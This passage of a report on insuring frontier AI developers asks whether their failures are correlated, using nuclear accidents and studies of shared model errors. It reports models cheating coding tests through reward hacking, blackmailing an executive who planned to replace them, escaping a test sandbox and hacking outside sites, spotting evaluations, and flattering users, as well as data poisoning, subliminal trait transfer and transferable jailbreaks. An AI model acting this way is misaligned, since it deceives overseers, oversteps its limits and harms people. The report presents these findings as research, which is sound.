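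The financial damage did spread to other operators. Japan's other reactors closed one after another for inspections and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. The government had created a fund to help Tokyo Electric compensate victims of the accident, and it required every nuclear operator to contribute. The other operators therefore had to pay into a pool when they could least afford to, because most or all of their reactors were idle.

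### Cracks in the French fleet

In autumn 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux, one of its newest nuclear plants. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks when exposed to hot water. EDF soon found similar cracks at other reactors. It mainly blamed the layout of the pipes, which put extra stress on the welds. The layout varied between reactor designs, so the problem was worst in 16 of the newer reactors and mild in most of the older ones.

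By spring 2022, EDF had 12 of its 56 reactors out of service for corrosion checks or repairs. Its French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, although ordinary maintenance accounted for part of the drop. The company lost €17.9 billion that year, partly because it had to buy expensive replacement power and the government made it sell electricity cheaply. No pipe burst and no radiation escaped, so the public had no injuries to claim for.

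If 12 separate companies had owned those reactors, they would all have lost income from one design flaw in the same year. They might have filed 12 claims with a property and outage mutual, but they would have filed none with a liability pool.

### Correlated flaws do not always mean correlated claims

These cases involve three kinds of correlation: reactors can share a flaw, they can shut down together, and their operators can owe damages to the public at the same time. Only the last draws on a liability pool.

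| Event | Shared flaw or hazard | Effect on other reactors | Operators with claims from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Valve and training problems also present at Davis-Besse | Temporary closures of similar reactors and new costs for all | One |
| Fukushima | Tsunami that reached plants of three companies | All Japanese reactors idle by May 2012 | One |
| French corrosion | Pipe layout common to several plants | 12 of 56 reactors closed for checks or repairs | None |

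Shutdowns partly explain why no number in the last column is above one. When engineers find a dangerous flaw at one reactor, the operator or the regulator can close similar reactors before they have accidents. The closed reactors lose income, but the shutdowns prevent what might have been several liability claims.

Shutdowns can still weaken the pool, because its members pay retrospective premiums out of the income from their reactors. An operator that proves its ability to pay with a cash-flow statement is usually relying on revenue from running plants. If a $15 billion accident led the commission to close a third of the fleet for a year, the owners of the closed reactors would owe premiums with much less revenue to pay them. Trout's worry that one AI disaster would hurt the whole industry therefore has nuclear precedents, even though claims from the public have never hit several nuclear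 operators at once.

### How much the record can prove

The record shows that serious nuclear accidents are rare, but whether they are independent depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. Three accidents dominate the history of nuclear power: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They happened years apart, in different countries and under different operators, which fits the idea that companies fail independently. But they destroyed five reactors, and three of them failed together at Fukushima. A pool that treated every reactor as a separate risk would have badly underestimated the danger at sites with several reactors. The United States has the same problem, since the 94 reactors operating there in 2020 stood on 56 sites.

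A few decades without a double accident cannot prove that operators are independent. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of a core-damage accident at 5% over ten years, apparently for the whole US fleet. If accidents were independent, two would occur in the same year about once in 76,000 years. If 1% of accidents set off a second one through a shared flaw, double accidents would be about five times as common, but fifty years of records would almost certainly show none in either case. Even if double accidents happened once a century on average, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in fifty years.

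It therefore seems fair to call nuclear liability claims "largely independent" between operators. This judgment has to rest mainly on what engineers know about distance, design differences and precautionary shutdowns, because the statistical evidence is too limited to establish it. It does not apply to reactors on the same site or to operators' incomes after a major accident.

The pool's retrospective layer has even less of a record, because no operator has ever had to pay into it. Three Mile Island used only about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available, and the Congressional Research Service reports that no US accident has ever exceeded the private insurance layer. A worse accident easily could exceed it. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' own risk studies, which put the off-site cost of the most severe accidents at $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on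 the plant.

A US accident like Fukushima, involving three reactors on one site, would strain the pool much more than a single meltdown. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, because the industry would owe a full set of retrospective premiums for each reactor in the accident. It cites media reports that Fukushima's damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The maximum that owners could owe each year per US reactor would triple to about $74 million. Arceneaux and colleagues found that some owners might be unable to pay once the annual assessment passed $50 million, and their analysis used the finances of companies whose reactors were still running.

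## What do frontier developers share that could make them fail together?

Frontier developers train on much of the same text, buy from many of the same suppliers, and use similar methods to make their models useful and safe. Any of these could spread one fault to several companies, just as the Fukushima reactors melted down together because they stood on the same stretch of coast. The shared faults that have become public have mostly been small. Internet infrastructure fails most visibly, but it is probably not the biggest concern for a liability pool.

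### Sharing among developers and sharing among customers

Trout and colleagues sort the causes of accumulation risk in AI into three kinds. A single point of failure is one product or company on which many others depend. Correlation, in their narrower use of the word, means that one outside trigger raises losses across many separate systems, as when attackers find a weakness that every model has. Systemic risk comes from interactions among AI agents, which are models that act with little supervision. The table lists the six sources they identify, with a last column added for this report.

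| Source of risk | Kind | Whose losses it mainly links |
|---|---|---|
| A legal change that widens liability | Correlation | Developers and customers |
| Reliance on three large cloud companies | Single point of failure | Developers and customers |
| Reliance on a few applications and tools | Single point of failure | Mostly customers |
| Reliance on a few model developers | Single point of failure | Customers of the same developer |
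| Weaknesses common to the technology | Correlation | Developers and customers |
| Unexpected behaviour when agents interact | Systemic | Anyone whose agents interact |

For a mutual pool, the last column matters more than the middle one. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so eager to please that it reinforced some users' delusions, and withdrew it about a week later. The update was an accumulation risk for an insurer of the businesses that relied on the model, but in a pool of developers it would have been a loss specific to OpenAI.

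Insurers have written mostly about AI developers' customers, because those customers buy their policies. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists dependence on AI vendors as one of six ways AI changes insured losses. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a longer treatment, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, on November 23, 2026. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the Zurich publication distinguishes concentration, where many organisations rely on one provider, from correlation, where systems with no common provider fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic.

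The Zurich study also sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. A failure at a shared cloud company would belong in the second zone, for risks that have identifiable causes but can hit many companies at once. A bad tendency hidden in several developers' models would probably belong in the fourth, for risks whose cause and scale are both hard to predict. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that it does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It shows that a large insurer takes the problem seriously, but it does not give a pool a value to use for ρ.

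### Public web data

Developers train their models mostly on text collected from the public web. Much of it has come from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on some version of the archive. Leading developers now disclose very little about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it still overlaps.

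Because anyone can publish on the web, an attacker can poison training data by planting text that makes models trained on it behave badly. A small number of documents may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on data that contained planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt. That number hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot count on the volume of clean data to dilute the poison. However, gibberish is a mild harm, and the largest model tested was still far smaller than a frontier model.

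The closest thing to a real case across several developers involves propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from a pro-Russian network of websites. Overall, they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found a rate of only 5%, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Some of the chatbots also searched the web as they answered, so the false stories may not have been in their training data. Either way, the same bad pages reached competing companies' products.

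Several things make it less likely that poisoned web data would affect every developer. Developers copy the web at different times, filter it differently, and mix in licensed and synthetic data that rivals lack. Later stages of training may also remove or bury a planted behaviour. Trout and colleagues list the poisoning of every developer's training data as a weakness common to the technology, but say that researchers have only demonstrated such attacks and that none has caused a major loss.

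### Data vendors and software suppliers

After initial training, developers pay people to write example answers and rate the model's answers, often hiring them through the same few vendors. If one vendor's staff tend to prefer confident answers to accurate ones, that preference can end up in several companies' models. The vendors also hold a lot of confidential material. Before Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Scale had worked for Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI at the same time. That month, Business Insider found that Scale had left documents about its projects for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link.

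A more serious breach followed in the spring of 2026. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free package that many companies use to connect their software to models from different developers. One victim was Mercor, a vendor of training data whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The fault passed from a free tool to a vendor and then to several developers, most of whom would have had no reason to think about the vendor's use of that tool.

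Flaws can also spread when programmers copy code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo traced one piece of unsafe code from Meta's software for running its Llama models into products from Nvidia and Microsoft and two popular open-source packages. Each team had apparently copied it from another without noticing the problem. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, creates a similar risk. Anthropic introduced it, OpenAI and Google adopted it, and Trout and colleagues say one vulnerability in it could affect almost all agents.

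Hugging Face, a site where companies publish and download models and datasets, is another shared supplier. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised some of the site's systems. The test should have been isolated from the internet. A malicious intruder could have tried to tamper with files that many other companies download.

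Suppliers' flaws are easier to fix than most others on the list, because one patch to a shared package fixes it for everyone who installs the update. Trout and colleagues note that researchers rather than criminals have found most of the documented flaws. The breaches at vendors exposed secrets and personal data, which can lead to lawsuits, but a company as rich as Anthropic could probably pay the resulting claims. If a tool let attackers steal several developers' most dangerous models, the losses could be more than even such a company could pay.

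### Chips, clouds and networks

On November 18, 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, doubled in size after a change to a database. The software that read the file could not handle the larger version, so parts of the network stopped working for about three hours. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was at fault, but both relied on Cloudflare. Google carries its own traffic, so it did not depend on Cloudflare in the same way.

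Cloud computing is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of it, according to Trout and colleagues. Some of these suppliers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and has agreed to supply OpenAI. A failure at Google's data centres could therefore interrupt three frontier developers at once, including Google itself.

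Outages bring bad publicity, but most of the harm is lost business, which ends when service returns. Large developers limit the harm further by using several cloud providers. Trout and colleagues think the big cloud companies are now more dependable than the developers whose models run on them. The 2024 IT outage, which Zurich's study uses as its example of shared dependence, was worse because a security company's faulty update disabled about 8.5 million devices, many of which had to be repaired by hand.

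Hardware faults could in principle make a model's answers worse without stopping it from working. In the summer of 2025, some of Claude's answers became noticeably worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced part of the trouble to a bug in the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's own chips. The bug sometimes made Claude skip the most likely next word. Google runs Gemini on the same family of chips, yet no matching problem at Google came to light. Anthropic had changed its code in a way that happened to expose the bug. Evidently, two companies can depend on the same component without failing together if they use it differently.

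Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated link in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed them. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would reduce every developer's income in the same year, and therefore their ability to pay retrospective premiums, even though it would not give anyone a reason to sue them.

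### Training methods and similar incentives

Developers can end up with the same flaw even if they have no supplier in common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI progress depends increasingly on "post-training", the stage after initial training, where developers do most of their reinforcement learning. Each developer builds its own graders and keeps most of its training tasks secret, but they all have the same problem because a grader only imperfectly measures what the developer wants.

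*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the consequences with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. When attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, even if the grader never checks for it.

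Suppose a coding model cheats in 20% of its attempts by writing code meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Cheating attempts pass 90% of the time and honest ones 50%. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to how often it passes, the covariance between cheating and passing is 0.064 and the average pass rate is 0.58, so one round of training raises the share of cheating by 0.064/0.58, or about 11 percentage points. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. The table follows this model's developer and two others.

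| Rounds of training | Cheating, starting at 20% | Cheating, starting at 5% | Starting at 20%, but the grader catches half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 8% |

The models that began at 20% and 5% end up nearly alike, although their developers exchanged no data or code, because both graders miss the same kind of cheating. When a grader catches half of the cheating, cheating earns less reward than honest work and becomes less common. The shared gap in their graders therefore links these companies, and if one developer closes the gap, its failures are no longer correlated with the others'.

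*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a small simulation. The researchers rewarded only the quality of an action and varied the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, much as the equation predicted. If no action showed the trait at the start, training could not create it. For models from separate developers to acquire the same trait this way, they would each need to start with at least a trace of it, which similar web data could give them.

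Safety researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its users or developers intended. Pleasing the grader helps with every task, unlike a trick for passing coding tests, which helps only with code. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour such a goal because it reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations. *Physics of RL* explores the idea in a toy model, where sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

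A more formal version comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. If that is right, the commercial incentive to build general-purpose models pushes every frontier developer towards the same hazard, even if none of them copies another.

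Direct evidence is thin and somewhat contradictory. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model from a different organisation, and found no such effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited to produce one, but so far the effect has appeared in only one developer's model.

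There is better evidence that several companies share a milder flaw, sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It also found that people who compare answers sometimes prefer a flattering one to a correct one. The companies had trained their assistants on judgments of this kind, and the assistants learned to flatter users.

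In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their best models had hacked outside websites during internal cybersecurity tests. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that observers disagree about whether this shows dangerous models or careless network security. The answer affects how to prevent a repeat, but either way two leading developers made much the same mistake within months of each other, and neither developer's mistake caused the other's.

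### Safeguards

Most frontier developers protect their models in similar ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with a second model, and test for dangerous abilities before release. If somebody discovers a general way to defeat one of these methods, every company that relies on it becomes more vulnerable at the same time.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreaks on small open models and tested them on commercial models they could not inspect. The jailbreaks worked up to 84% of the time on two OpenAI models and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. This looks more like the pool in which one firm always escapes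 than like a common shock. These models are now old and developers have since added defences, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products.

Developers that test their models in similar ways before release could all miss the same dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A few outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, also test models from more than one developer, so a blind spot in their methods could affect all of those models.

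Developers do not use identical safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. These frameworks are plans, and two firms can meet similar commitments in quite different ways. Trout and colleagues also think people underrate the benefit of rapid patching. Much of the technology changes every few months, so a common weakness may not last long enough to accumulate decades of hidden claims, as asbestos did. Rapid patching helps less against attacks that do their damage within hours.

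### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a cheap way to copy abilities, but it can also copy mistakes. Sometimes it happens by accident. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that some had ended up in Grok's training data.

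Deliberate distillation can happen on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The leading American developers forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs and try to detect those who do. Since it is mostly companies behind the leaders that copy the leaders' models, the importance of this copying depends on whom a pool admits. There would be little of it within a pool of the three or four leaders, but a pool that also admitted their imitators could have several members whose models inherited flaws from the same source.

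A student model can pick up its teacher's faults even when somebody has checked the training data carefully, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher sometimes recommended violence.

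The effect appeared only when teacher and student began as the same model, or nearly so, and a short derivation explains why. Write θ for the settings that both models start with, and θ + εd for the teacher's settings after it has acquired a trait, where d is a direction and ε is small. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its settings. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJd. A small step of training on those outputs moves the student's settings in the direction εJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

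d · (εJᵀJd) = ε|Jd|² ≥ 0

This can never be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not away from it. This holds for input about any subject, including numbers. If the student starts from different settings, its J differs and the result no longer follows.

That condition is reassuring for a pool of frontier developers, since they generally train their own models from scratch. Hidden traits should pass much more easily between successive models at one company, or among companies that build on the same downloadable model, than between these developers. But faults that show in the text itself, such as a false belief or a habit of refusing harmless questions, can pass between any two models.

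### Agents that affect one another

Two developers might also fail together because their products interact. Trout and colleagues treat this systemic risk as separate from the others because it could arise even among models with nothing in common. Agents from different companies already exchange messages and work in the same online environments. They might fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against the interests of the people they work for. A malicious instruction might also cause one agent to pass it on to others, as a computer worm spreads.

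The cases so far are small. In early 2023 people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study such multi-agent failures full-time. They also point out that existing protections, such as limits on how many requests a customer can send, mainly help individual companies manage demand and were not designed to stop harmful behaviour from spreading across a network.

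Backup arrangements also link developers. Many businesses that build on one developer's model keep a second developer's ready in case the first stops working. This protects them from an ordinary outage, but when they switch, the second developer gets a sudden surge in demand. In June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down on the same morning, and TechCrunch suggested that users fleeing ChatGPT might have overloaded the others, though no company confirmed this. If the second model has the same flaw as the first, switching doesn't protect the customer, and both developers are then implicated in the failure.

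## How strongly are the failures of different developers' models correlated?

Researchers usually measure this correlation by giving many models the same test and counting how often they fail on the same items. Nearly all of these studies have found many more joint failures than would occur if the models failed independently. Tests of harmful behaviour have given less uniform results, because some developers' models misbehave in most runs and others almost never do. None of this research measures legal damages, so a liability pool cannot take its value of ρ directly from these studies.

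### Why separate models fail on the same inputs

Two models can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics for ordinary software in the 1980s, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI models that write and check code. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two models fail on input x. Even if their failures on any particular input are independent, the chance that both fail on an input chosen at random is

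P(both fail) = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all inputs. The product E[a] · E[b] is what someone who assumed independence would predict. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard. Two models each fail on a random half of the hard inputs, chosen separately for each model, and never on the rest, so each fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but they both fail on 2.5%, ten times as many. The correlation between their failures is 0.47, although the models have nothing in common except that they face the same hard inputs.

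Most of the studies below cannot separate this effect from a flaw that two developers share. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a pair of systems and has to be measured. Two models from unrelated companies may still have learned from the same public text.

### Wrong answers and wrong forecasts

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They collected multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

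Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice questions include wrong answers that look right. Students in a class would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters more to a pool.

Sharing a developer made surprisingly little difference. Two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

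In a simulated job market, every employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, the figure was around 20%.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even stronger correlation between models' errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

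That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training, although removing the most suspicious questions barely changed the result.

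### Questions that every model gets wrong

The worst year for a pool is one in which every member has a loss, and agreement between pairs of models is a poor guide to how often that happens. Josef Chen measured how often models all fail together by giving 330 open-ended mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%. Those 17 made up nearly a third of the roughly 54 questions that the best single model missed.

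He compared this with the prediction of a standard model of correlated errors, a version of the Gaussian copula. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which every model j receives a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √r · U + √(1 − r) · e_j

U is the same for all models and is low for hard questions, e_j is model j's own luck, and r is the correlation between any two models' scores. Model j gets the question wrong when its score falls below a threshold, which researchers set to match the model's overall error rate.

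With r fitted to Chen's data, this model predicts that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of questions. A version with a separate correlation for every pair predicts 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess over these predictions to a "common mode", a small set of questions that every model fails. The common shock in the five-firm example has the same structure, which a Gaussian copula cannot reproduce.

An insurer could easily make the mistake of using the correlation between failures (0.53) where the calculation needs the correlation between hidden scores (0.78). Chen did this in an earlier version of the analysis, and the prediction came out 32 times too low.

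The main weakness of the result is that it depends on 17 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1% for the true rate. Every model could also appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong, so a handful of bad keys could account for much of the excess. The gap between prediction and observation grew with the number of models, from nothing for two to a factor of 2.5 for all 67, so it would probably be much smaller for a pool of five developers.

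Chen repeated the test on other tasks, in some cases with fewer models.

| Task | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder open-ended mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The two science rows come from the same set of questions. Removing the answer options made the questions harder, but it also removed the chance of a lucky guess. If all 52 models in the multiple-choice test guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look much safer than it is. Most real work has no list of options, so the free-response figures are probably the better guide.

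### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all, and taking a majority vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

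*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the programmers. Each of 23 models from several developers tried to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts were good enough to test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

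Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the coding agent, the software that runs the model, reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Among programs with at least one failure, 65% of pairs written with the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written with different agents.

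Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million cases to 131. Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial screening had no failures, so the result looks more like a pool in which one firm avoids failure than one in which all fail together. The experiment covers a single task, and Ron and colleagues trace some of the failures to ambiguities in the task's instructions.

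In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On the average problem, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance.

They also found that a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that share fell to 24%. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring lost diversification, but a vote is only loosely like an insurance pool. If two of the five programs fail, the other three can still outvote them, whereas five firms with $4 billion each can pay for one $20 billion loss but not two.

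Nogueira and colleagues report that programs' failures were even more alike on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, than on ordinary tests. Edge cases matter because catastrophes are more likely to start with unusual inputs than with ordinary ones, but much of the reported increase may come from how they score similarity. Their score is the ordinary correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so a perfect match would score 3 on the ordinary tests and about 4.4 on the edge cases. The average score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, which implies that the correlation rose only from roughly 0.7 to just under 0.8.

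### Do better models fail more alike?

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed on their wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. This is relevant to a frontier pool because its members would all have highly capable models.

Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in trading. They gave seven models 64 invented scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in all 21 pairs. Pairs with higher capability scores matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

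The variance of these remainders was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models reduced it, but no number of models could bring it below 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of 0.48, which is close to the value in the five-firm example only by coincidence.

The provider result is weaker than it seems because the seven models probably included only three pairs from the same company, too few to detect a modest effect. Most of the models were small and cheap. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would. A trade that the price gap does not explain is also not necessarily a mistake.

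In a second experiment, every trader in a simulated market received commentary that wrongly described the share as overvalued. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did among traders who bought and sold at random. Models from both Anthropic and Google followed the false commentary. No market contained more than one model, so the experiment does not directly measure correlation between developers, but it suggests that the same false information could mislead several companies' models at once.

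Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The least correlated pair they report, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80 on their measure, compared with 2.40 for a pair of weak models. The findings may differ partly because the two groups counted different things. As models improve, more of the questions they still miss may have a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key, and models would naturally agree on those. Nogueira and colleagues instead counted which tests a program failed, regardless of its output.

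Even if greater capability raises the correlation, it doesn't necessarily raise the total risk, because better models may make fewer or smaller errors. The diversification floor is ρσ², so if ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² halved, the floor would fall by a sixth.

### How few attacks compromise a group of models

Accidental mistakes are only part of the danger, because an attacker can look for weaknesses on purpose. A measure from Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, comes closer to what a pool needs. Take a group of M models and a harmful request that all of them should refuse. Let k be the smallest number of distinct attacks that, between them, make at least a chosen share of the models comply. Systemic adversarial robustness is then

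S = k / M

S is 1 if eight models each need a separate attack, and 1/8 if one attack works on all eight, which makes the group a monoculture for an attacker. Attacks can have the same success rates on the individual models in two groups, yet S can differ greatly between the groups depending on whether the same attacks work on every model.

They applied the measure before and after distillation, training the models in each group first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model in a group.

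| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Even before distillation, compromising the eight models took fewer than eight attacks, so some of their weaknesses overlapped. Distillation increased the overlap in both groups. It also weakened the models individually, which could account for part of the change. In a third group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5%, while the systemic measure for attacks that compromise 85% of the group fell by 15%.

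Anyone can download and retrain these models, and the researchers deliberately trained all of them on the same teachers' outputs. The figures therefore apply better to a pool that includes developers who imitate the leaders than to a pool of leaders alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also note that their search gives an upper limit on k, so a more skilled attacker might need fewer attacks than the table shows.

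### Harmful behaviour differs between developers

The first large comparison of harmful behaviour suggested that different developers' models behaved much alike. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Most models resorted to blackmail. iAfrica listed blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1.

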